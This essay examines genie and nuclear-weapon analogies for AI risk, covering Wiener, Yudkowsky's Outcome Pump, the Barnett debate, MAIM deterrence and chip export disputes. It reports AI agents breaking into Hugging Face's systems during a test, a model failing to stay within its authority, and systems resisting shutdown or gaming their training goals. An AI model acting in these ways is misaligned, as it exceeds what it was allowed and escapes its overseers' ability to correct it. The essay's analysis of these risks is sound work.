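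By 1960, people were already mixing the image of a genie that takes wishes too literally with that of a genie that is dangerous to release. That year Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. It lists the *Arabian Nights* tale of the fisherman and the genie among stories in which magic is literal-minded. But the fisherman's mistake in that tale is to break the seal on the jar, because the genie has vowed to kill whoever frees him, not because he misreads a wish.

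### What people can put back

In the tale, the genie does go back into the jar, despite the proverb that he can't be put back. As Wiener retells it in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), the fisherman plays on the genie's vanity, gets him to show how so great a being fitted into so small a jar, then claps the lid on and throws the jar into the sea. The fisherman succeeded because he was cleverer than the genie, but nobody could count on outwitting a superintelligence. Whether present-day AI can be put back depends on what has got out.

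Most people use the strongest AI models over the internet. These models run on computers that their developers own or rent, so a developer can withdraw a model by switching it off. That doesn't undo what the model has already done. Customers keep the code it wrote for them, and anyone it helped break into a network still has the files they stole.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can no longer withdraw the model. Anyone can copy the file, and deleting the original doesn't affect the copies. The developer can't force a correction on those copies either, and users with some skill can train the safeguards away. The proverb that you can't put the genie back in the bottle is nearly true in this case. The need for expensive chips still limits the use of large models, and governments could try to control those chips somewhat as they control weapons materials.

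Even if people deleted every copy of an AI system, they would still know how to make another. Wiener wrote in 1954 that arming ourselves is, in the long run, no different from arming our enemies. *The socialism of Norbert Wiener*, an article in the political journal Links, explains that a weapon's existence shows enemies that it is feasible, even if they can't discover its design. An AI system that does something new also shows rivals that it can be done. But they still need chips, data, engineers and time, so people can slow this spread even though they can't reverse it.

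A system that resisted being switched off might also be beyond recall, even if it ran on its developer's own computers. Instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect resistance from some systems. But Wiener pointed out in 1960 that people can also lose control of a machine that doesn't resist. If it works faster than they can follow, they may not know until too late that they should turn it off. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work well but no longer send signals about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand up. He also imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum production, whose owner could switch it off at any time but goes bankrupt before learning that he should have done so six months earlier.

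OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused or held back its own models several times in 2026. In July its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it announced a wider pause. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) then relayed the news that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests.

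So the proverb was wrong at least about OpenAI's control over these systems, because the company could stop training and keep a finished model from the public. But the pauses did not undo the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI could also resume. They are also little evidence that people could stop a superintelligence, since the systems that were paused were not able to prevent it.

### Caution before, resignation after

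People use the saying that a genie can't be put back in its bottle to argue for opposite policies. Before an AI system is released, the saying is a reason to wait, because a mistake would be permanent. Afterward, people use it to argue that regulation is pointless because the genie is already out.

Developers build one AI system after another, and each release is a separate decision. The resigned version of the genie analogy overlooks this by treating AI as a single genie that is already out of the bottle. Nobody can recall the weights published last year, but that is no reason to publish stronger ones next year. To conclude that the next system can't be prevented, one must also assume that some other developer would build it anyway. That may be true, but it is a claim about competition between companies and countries, and it needs its own evidence.

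The cautious version can also be too sweeping, because some releases can be reversed. If a model stays on its developer's computers, the developer can let a few thousand people use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong, which is often a good way to find faults. The proverb applies better to published weights, which can't be recalled, so the developer has to find the serious faults beforehand.

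### Wishes that come true as worded

Wiener's best example of magic that takes wishes literally is "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A couple get a dried paw that grants three wishes, and they wish for £200. Soon a man tells them that their son has died in an accident at the factory where he worked, and offers them £200 from the factory in sympathy. They wish their son back, something knocks at the door, and they use the third wish to send it away. According to Wiener, the danger of magic is that it grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for".

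Stuart Russell prefers the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. It differs slightly from the story of the couple, who wanted the money but would have refused the way it came. Midas got exactly the power he had asked for, but he had not considered what it would do to his food. In Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, which Wiener also used, the order itself was reasonable, but the boy who told a broom to fetch water couldn't remember the spell to stop it.

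Wiener expected learning machines to be literal in the same way. A machine set to win a game will aim only at winning under the rules. He worried about war games because he thought the United States and the Soviet Union might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. If the programmers' definition of victory left out their own side's survival, a machine might choose a strategy that won on points but led to their country's destruction.

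Wiener also explained that people mostly get away with careless wishes because they pursue a goal in stages, compare each result with what they had hoped for, and turn back if they don't like where it is going. They lose this protection when they build the whole process into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first automatically steered car unless it had a handle for taking over when it headed for a tree. A badly worded wish likewise does most harm when nobody can take it back.

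### One wish, repaired several times

People could solve the problem by wording their wishes better if careless wording were the only problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risk from AI and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to word a single wish better in a 2007 essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In the essay's scenario, your elderly mother is inside a burning building, you are in a wheelchair, and you have a device called an Outcome Pump.

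The pump has no mind. It contains a small time machine that keeps resetting time until an outcome the user has set it to favour occurs. The user sets the probability that each outcome triggers a reset. If an outcome *x* would normally happen with probability *p(x)* and triggers a reset with probability *r(x)*, the chance of ending up with *x* is proportional to *p(x)* × (1 − *r(x)*). For example, if heads triggers a reset 99 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent of the time, a fair coin will end up tails 99 times as often as heads.

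The pump can't take instructions in English, so you give it a photograph of your mother and set it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air and far from the centre of the building, which meets the condition you set.

You could rule out explosions, but then your mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky wrote a longer, legalistic wish as a parody. It defines "mother", requires her to be outside the walls, and forbids the device to blow up the building, make the walls crumble or wait until a rescue worker can carry out the body. It still doesn't require her to be alive, so the fall from the window would satisfy it.

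If you add that she must live, she might come out horribly burned. If you add that she must be healthy, a giant purple monster might carry her out unhurt but terrified, or she might end up safe on a desert island where you never see her again. You also care about things other than her. You would accept the family dog's death to save her, but not a neighbour's, and you may be unsure about a convicted murderer's. Each condition you add rules out a bad outcome you thought of, but the device can still produce the ones you didn't.

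The pump also has an emergency button for users who regret their wish. Pressing it almost always triggers a reset, which makes any future in which the user presses it very unlikely. The button can prevent disasters that nobody foresaw, but only if the user is able to press it. In Yudkowsky's story, a burning beam kills the user as they reach for the button, because their death prevents a press just as well as their being content would.

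Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality. A genie that already shared your values would be safe, but you would hardly need to tell it your wish.

The conclusion depends on how strongly the device favours some outcomes over others. Suppose firefighters have a 1 in 100 chance of rescuing her and the fatal explosion has a 1 in a million chance of happening. By the formula above, the explosion becomes more likely than the rescue only if the settings favour it by a factor of more than 10,000. A pump set only to favour her being outside would probably lead to the rescue. Yudkowsky's user asked for as much distance as possible, and extreme scores tend to come from strange events. So the essay is a stronger argument against giving a simple goal to a very powerful optimizer than against asking for things in general. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says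 that a genie without much power or intelligence is a separate case.

Another option is to have the genie ask questions. Nick Bostrom uses "genie" as a technical term for an AI system that carries out limited tasks, in contrast to a "sovereign" that pursues long-term goals on its own. *Task-directed AGI*, an article on the alignment website Arbital, suggests that a genie in this sense might be easier to make safe, partly because it could check with its user before and during a task. For that to work, the system has to recognize that an instruction is ambiguous, and "Get my mother out of the building" doesn't sound ambiguous to anyone who would never consider blowing the building up.

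### But language models know what people mean

The user of the Outcome Pump had to specify the goal with a photograph and a distance. A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT accepts the request in English and usually interprets it to mean that the mother should survive. People who tell the story of the literal genie seem to have predicted a mistake that these systems rarely make with simple requests.

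Matthew Barnett made the most careful version of this objection in October 2023 in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He agreed that researchers at MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. His claim was about what they called value identification, the problem of producing a function that people can consult and that reliably distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. An AI system that understood human values would not by itself solve this problem, because it might lie or say nothing. Barnett argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was substantial progress toward a solution, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer nearly as sound as an average person's.

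Barnett cited a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, to show that MIRI had thought this would be hard. Soares used the Disney version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse's broom floods the room, and called it a fairly realistic depiction of AI. He said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron. He thought MIRI should admit that this part of the problem had turned out easier than its researchers had suggested. He left open whether it would be hard to make a system care about the right outcomes.

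Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting something into the system's preferences, and that the complexity of human wishes mattered because it made that something more complicated. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need good bearings but isn't impossible to build for lack of them. In May 2024 he added a note to the top of his 2007 essay saying that it was about the complexity of human values and did not claim that an AI system would fail to understand them.

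The distinction he relies on, between understanding a wish and being motivated by it, is sound. Understanding a wish means being able to tell which outcomes the person would welcome, while being motivated by it means choosing actions because they lead to those outcomes. A con artist has to understand what his victim wants but isn't motivated by it. MIRI's own example, which Barnett quotes, is contraception. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but knowing this gives them no reason to throw away their contraceptives.

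But some popular accounts blurred the distinction. *Value is complex and fragile*, a retelling of the Outcome Pump for general readers, explains that a mind unlike ours "wouldn't know what not to do", using the example of a cake recipe that would have to forbid squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas. Someone who learned about the problem there could fairly conclude that language models had solved it. So could someone who knew only the genie stories, because the monkey's paw gives no sign of knowing what the couple meant.

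### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had written about a better-informed genie in a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He was answering people who thought that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to work out what its makers meant. In the passage that Barnett quotes, Bensinger replies that programmers have to write an early system's goals while neither they nor the system fully understand human values. The system may understand those values completely once it becomes a superintelligence, but it will still act on its original goals. The programmers can't solve this by telling the early system to adopt their real intentions later, because they would have to code that instruction too, and the early system would not understand it.

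Barnett points out that this genie is obedient. It pursues the exact objective in its code, whether or not that objective matches what the programmers had in mind.

The argument made good sense for a system that learned about people last, but it fits language models less well because they learn about people first. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a response to the extinction argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that a model trained on human writing has to represent ideas such as honesty and harmlessness very early. Developers can therefore refer to the idea of honesty while they shape the model's behaviour, which Bensinger's programmers could not do. Having the idea doesn't make the model honest, however.

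Bensinger conceded part of this. He said that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language so well before it matched people at science, and that this had changed some of their expectations. But he asked for a way to use that ability to make a superintelligence safe. One participant suggested making systems reason in plain words that people could read. Bensinger asked whether this solved a major part of the problem or only opened a line of research.

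Another participant had imagined a short piece of code that asks GPT what is good. Somebody replied that a program could just as well dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered, and that nobody thinks this would make a superintelligence safe. A critic of that comparison said that a stranger would be slower than the machine and would lack the context, while a language model built into the system would have access to all of the system's information. This seems right, but having a much better informed adviser doesn't ensure that the rest of the system follows the advice.

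Soares doubted that the adviser was good enough. He thought it could answer moral questions as well as an ordinary person and still be far from identifying a goal that a superintelligence could safely pursue to the limit. In his view, ordinary people couldn't identify such a goal directly either, though careful people might do it indirectly, for example by describing a process that would work out what humanity wants. Barnett asked him to name something people could do that models still couldn't do by 2028. Soares predicted that a model trained only on text from before 1990 would not invent such indirect methods by itself, but admitted that this was only a loose test of the ability in question.

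Better understanding may also help less than one would hope because, as another commenter on Barnett's post put it, a system with a better picture of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. A model that understands people well can represent both what they want and what gets their approval, and training might produce a system that pursues either. The important question is which kind of system training is more likely to produce.

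Barnett's evidence is about requests, which a language model usually interprets sensibly. But training responds only to a score, however well the finished model understands English. If anything in modern AI grants wishes literally, like the monkey's paw, it is training. There are recorded cases of systems that learned to score well in ways their developers did not want.

It is also hard to tell from outside whether a model cares about anything. One commenter asked those who said that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences how they knew this, and what they would expect to see if it were false. Vojta Kovařík, who shared MIRI's view of the problem, answered in the same discussion that he was willing to say current models do care about people's preferences, but he doubted that they care robustly. To care robustly, in his sense, a model must have no competing aims, apply the preferences correctly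 in new situations, and keep doing so under much stronger optimization. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make a model that users cannot trick into breaking its rules, without adding separate filters on its inputs or outputs.

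## Is advanced AI like nuclear weapons?

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons are mostly thinking about how much harm a technology can do and how scientists and governments have handled it. The comparison is less about whether an AI would care what people want, because a bomb has no preferences. They may mean that an AI catastrophe could kill as many people as a nuclear war, or that scientists are again warning of a danger before it exists. They may also mean that countries are in an arms race, that threats could deter rivals, or that the rules for nuclear technology would suit AI. Any of these claims could be true even if the others were false.

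The best-known claim is about the size of the harm. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as ...". The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had signed it, as had the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble, which explained that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to open up discussion.

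The sentence is about priorities. It lists AI alongside pandemics, which work nothing like bombs, so the only resemblance it relies on between AI and a bomb is that both might kill a great many people. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made a stronger claim by putting the risk from AI "on scale with nuclear war". Someone could sign the sentence while thinking that an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear war. The signatures are evidence that well-informed people are worried. The mention of nuclear war shows how worried they are, but it isn't a further reason to agree with them.

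### What researchers take from nuclear history

Most academic work on the comparison is about how to govern AI. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) searched two large journal databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language works that used nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She screened them by title, abstract and introduction, and followed up their reference lists. She kept 43 works, leaving out those that didn't engage enough with a nuclear case, made no recommendations about AI, or only wanted existing law to cover AI weapons.

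Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, sorted the works into four problem areas. Some use the 1940s to show how societies first deal with a transformative technology. Others are about security between rival states, international institutions and agreements, or safety rules within one country. The works on domestic safety, which Hatz calls quite optimistic, mostly cover nuclear power stations rather than bombs.

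Critics of the comparison usually list the differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Hatz replies that many authors use the comparison in ways that don't require the two to be very similar. They draw on concepts such as deterrence to describe exactly how two rivalries differ, and they take lessons from what failed. The comparison also makes bold proposals easier to discuss. For example, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy, which makes it harder to dismiss a similar idea for AI as unthinkable.

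Her selection rules probably favoured this result, because a writer who thought nuclear history irrelevant to AI would have had little reason to study a nuclear case. The cautionary lessons also depend on more similarity between the nuclear case and AI than they seem to, because a failed treaty is a warning only if the cause of its failure is present again. In many of her examples the cause is how governments treat each other, which may well be the same for AI even though the technologies are very different.

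The physicist Leo Szilárd worried about an atomic bomb before anyone had built one. He tried to persuade other physicists to keep their fission research secret, and he alerted politicians to the danger. Katja Grace, whose 2015 study Hatz reviews, concluded that he had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord (2022) pointed out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, despite its tight security. He inferred that AI developers can't put off safety research until just before they reach very powerful AI, because by then the main ideas would have leaked and rivals would be too close behind to leave them much time.

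Szilárd's example shows that scientists can sometimes foresee a danger. But he had a specific mechanism, a chain reaction, and physicists could soon test it by measuring neutrons. Nobody has an equally definite account of how a superintelligence would behave. We also remember Szilárd because he was right, and a fair measure of how well scientists foresee dangers would include those whose warnings proved wrong.

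### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Under the Baruch Plan, which it presented to the United Nations, countries would have handed over their atomic technology to an international organisation that controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. In a history that Hatz reviews, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) describe the period as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race.

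The Soviet Union objected to the order of events. America would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop trying to build its own bomb. If the plan had then collapsed, only America would have had bombs. Even if it had succeeded, only American scientists would have known how to build one. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), also in Hatz's review, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame Cold War tension, fears about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics, so a fairer plan might have failed too.

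A country will probably reject an agreement that locks in its rival's lead. The Soviet Union refused one because it expected to catch up and didn't trust America. If China sees its position in AI the same way, it has the same reason to refuse a freeze that leaves American companies ahead. But in 1946 only America had the bomb. If the gap between the two countries' AI systems is small, a freeze would put China at less of a disadvantage, which might make it easier to accept.

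The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was also unequal, because it allowed only five countries to have nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the five and accepted it. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable situation would be.

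Some proposals try to make an unequal agreement worth joining. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", would have member countries regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips to countries that stay out. The plan might attract countries with no hope of leading in AI, but it offers less to a rival that could make its own chips.

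### Can inspectors count chips as they count uranium?

Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested in 2023 that superintelligence might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its inspectors measure how much uranium or plutonium a plant holds and compare that with the plant's records. They treat about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so they know how large a discrepancy matters.

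The nearest thing to uranium in AI is the specialized chips used to train the largest models. Sastry and colleagues (2024), whose work Hatz reviews, argue that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Baker (2023) thinks checking an AI treaty could be no harder than the problems inspectors have already overcome with nuclear weapons, provided they concentrate on things they can verify, such as chips, and governments develop the methods in advance.

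Chips are harder to find than uranium because they aren't radioactive. No fixed number of chips corresponds to 8 kilograms of plutonium, since better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American models, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). The same data centre can also run a customer-service chatbot one week and dangerous research the next.

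The biggest difference is that people can copy a trained model. Unlike someone who steals a warhead, someone who steals a model's weights can make more copies, and the owner may not notice the theft because the original is still there. The blueprint for a bomb is also easy to copy, but it is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium. Stolen weights need only chips to run on, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Tracking chips could therefore help a great deal to prevent someone from training a dangerous model in secret, but it would help much less once the weights have leaked.

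Inspection can fail even with uranium, as when North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors and built a bomb. Hatz reports that most of the works she read on an "IAEA for AI" stress the limits of the IAEA model, and that many authors would rather combine features of several institutions than copy one.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Under mutual assured destruction, or MAD, each superpower could survive a nuclear attack well enough to destroy the attacker, so neither gained anything by striking first. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose something similar for AI, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument, with details from a later defence of it, goes like this:

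1. A country that alone had a superintelligence could quickly develop weapons that overwhelmed its rivals, perhaps including their nuclear forces.
2. The rivals could not trust it to use the system peacefully, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system.
3. They would therefore rather sabotage the project than let it succeed.
4. They could do so, because leading AI projects depend on huge data centres that are hard to bury, on fragile supply chains and on companies with poor security.
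5. A government that expected sabotage would not try to build a superintelligence on its own.

Attacks would start with secret sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then the bombing of data centres, and then a wider conflict. The main trigger would be what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the work of designing better AI systems.

MAD relied on retaliation after an attack and let both sides keep their weapons, whereas MAIM relies on striking first so that nobody gets the weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that the parallel with MAD is only a teaching aid and that America's action against Iran's nuclear programme is a closer precedent. This is a good answer to critics who say MAIM doesn't meet the conditions for MAD, but it also means that the decades without a nuclear war are no evidence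 that MAIM would work. The record of attacks on nuclear programmes is more relevant, and it is mixed. For example, the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025).

MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The forbidden act must require crossing a line that others can monitor and everyone understands. The threatening country must have the means and the will to carry out its threat. The other side must stand to lose more from the threatened punishment than it could gain from the act, and it must care about such losses.

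MIRI thinks the line is the biggest problem. AI systems are taking over AI research gradually, so a country could approach a recursion in many steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect countries to get them by threatening sabotage. But a country that can't see what its rival is doing doesn't know when to make the threat. MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than cause delays. In the war games it describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. A country that expected to rule the world might accept a delay, and then only the threat of a wider war would deter it.

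Jason Ross Arnold, author of the AI Frontiers essay, worries more about mistakes. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and conclude that it was about to build a superintelligence. They might also miss a new algorithm that put China ahead. High stakes make false alarms more dangerous. Suppose a government thinks that permanent domination by its rival would be 20 times as bad as the conflict an attack would start, and that an attack would certainly work. It would have reason to attack if it saw more than a 1 in 20 chance that the rival was about to succeed. Near that threshold, about 19 attacks in 20 would hit a project that wasn't about to succeed.

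Better security could also make MAIM less stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers protected their projects against hackers and saboteurs, the only threat left would be a missile attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney say it is unclear whether MAIM is meant as a prediction or a recommendation. They assess it as a prediction and doubt that countries will behave this way.

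Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Spies and military hackers will prepare attacks on foreign data centres regardless of what anyone publishes. They say most projections have recursive AI self-improvement taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet the threat still seems to deter other countries.

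Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the temptation to sabotage a rival doesn't depend on MAIM. But they also want countries to become more accepting of sabotage meant to stop a superintelligence, which would make an attack prompted by a false alarm easier to justify. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, pointed out that a country that gave up its AI project would lose about as much as one whose project was attacked, so the threat might not deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful because it would slow the project down and reveal the country's intentions. They don't expect a country to press on despite such threats, but their answer weakens the proposal, because slowing a project that goes ahead is much less than the outcome promised in the last step of the original argument.

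Other researchers draw a different lesson from the Cold War. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making America's AI industry more resilient, partly because they think it's dangerous for countries to believe that the first to build AGI will gain a lasting advantage. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war. A country that expects to survive coming second has less reason to attack the leader. Resilience is closer than MAIM to how MAD worked, because the superpowers could wait once they knew that their forces would survive a first strike. But resilience wouldn't help if the first superintelligence escaped everyone's control.

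### Arms races, and a weapon that acts by itself

Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, although people often apply it to the United States and China. Scholars reject it because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, but they accept that there could be an arms race in military AI. Stafford and colleagues (2022), whose work Hatz reviews, combine a model of nuclear rivalry with a model of companies competing for a patent. In their model, spending more on safety can increase the risk, because it encourages competitors to release less mature systems sooner. Competition is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched.

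Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing. They argued that it encourages developers to neglect safety and makes it harder for countries to cooperate. If the talk started a real race, it would also raise the risk of conflict. They suggested describing AI development as a shared project instead. They did not measure whether the word "race" changed what any government or company did.

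AI also differs from bombs in a way that matters a great deal for existential risk. A bomb does nothing until somebody uses it, and the country that builds one first controls it, whereas a country that wins a race to build a misaligned superintelligence may not control it and would be in as much danger as the country that lost. Deterrence might also fail. It works on governments because they fear for their cities and their power, but nobody knows what a superintelligence would fear, if anything.

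The comparison with bombs therefore leaves out the step in the argument for AI risk that people find hardest to believe, which is that a machine might do great harm against the wishes of everyone who built it. Nuclear reactors illustrate this step better, since a reactor can melt down even though nobody wants it to. Wasil and colleagues (2024), whose work is included in Hatz's review, recommend applying a principle of nuclear safety regulation to AI. Under this principle, which they call affirmative safety, developers must show that their activities keep certain risks below set levels. Another work in the review looks at nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator pay for an accident and requires insurance. But engineers understand why a reactor overheats, and an overheating reactor doesn't act to prevent them from shutting it down.

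### Electricity, factories and a privately owned bomb

Sceptics about AI risk often prefer to compare AI to electricity, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy at a similar pace, and they would rather make society resilient to its misuse than try to restrict who can have it.

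The history of electricity is a good reason to expect slow change where people have to reorganize their work, but it is a much weaker guide to uses that don't require this. A hacker with a new AI system can attack a hospital without waiting for the hospital to adopt AI. In April 2026, Patel described Anthropic's claim that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. Anthropic kept the model from the public while software companies fixed the vulnerabilities. This was a form of resilience, but it was possible only because Anthropic controlled who could use the model.

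The comparison also has a consequence that many AI companies would not like, because no government would let a private company own nuclear weapons and decide how the army could use them. This became a practical question in early 2026, when the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The technology analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself compared AI to nuclear weapons. Thompson wrote that if a private company had built such weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy that company.

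Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, agrees that the government would not tolerate a private nuclear monopoly, but he rejects the comparison. A bomb does one thing, whereas he thinks AI is more like the whole process of industrialization, which also produced chemical weapons, bombers and the atomic bomb. Free countries responded by banning or regulating particular weapons, not by giving their governments control of every factory. He also notes that several companies can build advanced AI, so the government could have bought it from one of Anthropic's competitors. He would change his mind if one organisation were so far ahead that it could take over the world.

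Patel's comparison is a good argument against a government takeover of the whole AI industry, because it includes the ordinary uses that the comparison to the bomb leaves out. He would instead ban specific harmful uses, such as cyberattacks, that would also be unacceptable if a person carried them out. Such bans work when a person decides to do harm, but they don't cover a system that does harm during training or testing without anyone telling it to, because no user has broken a rule. Patel also worries that a government could abuse vague terms such as "catastrophic risk" to punish companies it dislikes, and the dispute with Anthropic shows this worry is reasonable.

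Other writers think the government has the stronger case. The Noahpinion post *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* argues that a nation-state must have a monopoly on the use of force, so some conflict between governments and AI companies is inevitable. The journalist Derek Thompson asked Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark why people apply the nuclear comparison to almost everything except private control. Clark said Anthropic had worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test its models on nuclear technology. He presented this as a good example of companies and government working together, with some things left to the government alone.

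People can use different comparisons for different purposes, and Amodei has likened AI's effect on policy to that of both nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution. The risk is that people will pick whichever comparison supports what they already want. A company might cite nuclear weapons to argue that its foreign rivals should not get chips, then cite industrialization to argue that its own government should leave it alone. Both positions can be right, but each needs a reason that doesn't depend on the choice of comparison.

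### Selling chips to China

Amodei used the nuclear comparison again in January 2026, when the United States was about to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chips to China. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him as saying that the sale was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". According to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026), he added that it was like selling the weapons and then bragging that Boeing had made the casings. He was presumably mocking the argument that America benefits when other countries build their AI on American hardware.

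Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the comparison "lunacy" when Patel put it to him in an interview that April. Patel tried a milder version, that computing power is like enriched uranium in having both good and bad uses. Huang called that a "lousy" analogy and said one might as well apply the argument to memory chips or electricity. In May, according to Tom's Hardware, he said that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics chips and that he recommends them to his family, but that he doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody.

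Huang is right that a chip is not a bomb, since a country that buys chips still has to train a model and find a harmful use for it. But the graphics chip in a family's computer is a poor guide to what a government could do with a data centre full of much more powerful ones. Enriched uranium is a closer comparison because it is also an ingredient, and the case for restricting it depends on how much a buyer already has and how much more it needs to make a weapon.

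Patel and Huang's real disagreement was about the effects of selling chips to China. Patel cited estimates that China could produce only about a tenth as much computing power as America, and argued that any additional chips would help it train better models and run more copies of them. Patel also argued that America could use its lead to fix its software before China had a model as good at hacking. Huang replied that China already had plenty of chips, energy and researchers, and that refusing to sell would only push its developers towards Chinese hardware. Evidence about Chinese factories could settle much of this without any comparison to bombs or uranium. Huang and Amodei also had money at stake, since Huang sells the chips and Amodei's company competes with the Chinese developers who would use them.

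Huang also called for more dialogue with China about how people should not use AI. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, to talk before a misunderstanding led to war. A hotline can also help with AI, even if chips do not resemble warheads, as long as one government might mistake another's accident for an attack. But the superpowers knew where their own missiles were, while an AI incident may begin inside a company that has not yet noticed it or told its government.

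## What do real cases of AI systems gaming their goals show?

People can also explain the danger by pointing to existing AI systems that game their goals, rather than comparing AI to apes, genies or bombs. These systems are about as close as real machines come to a genie that grants a wish to the letter. This argument depends on the assumption that developers will train future systems in much the same way, so the fault may return in a more harmful form. Experiments can test at least part of this reasoning.

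### The boat that went in circles

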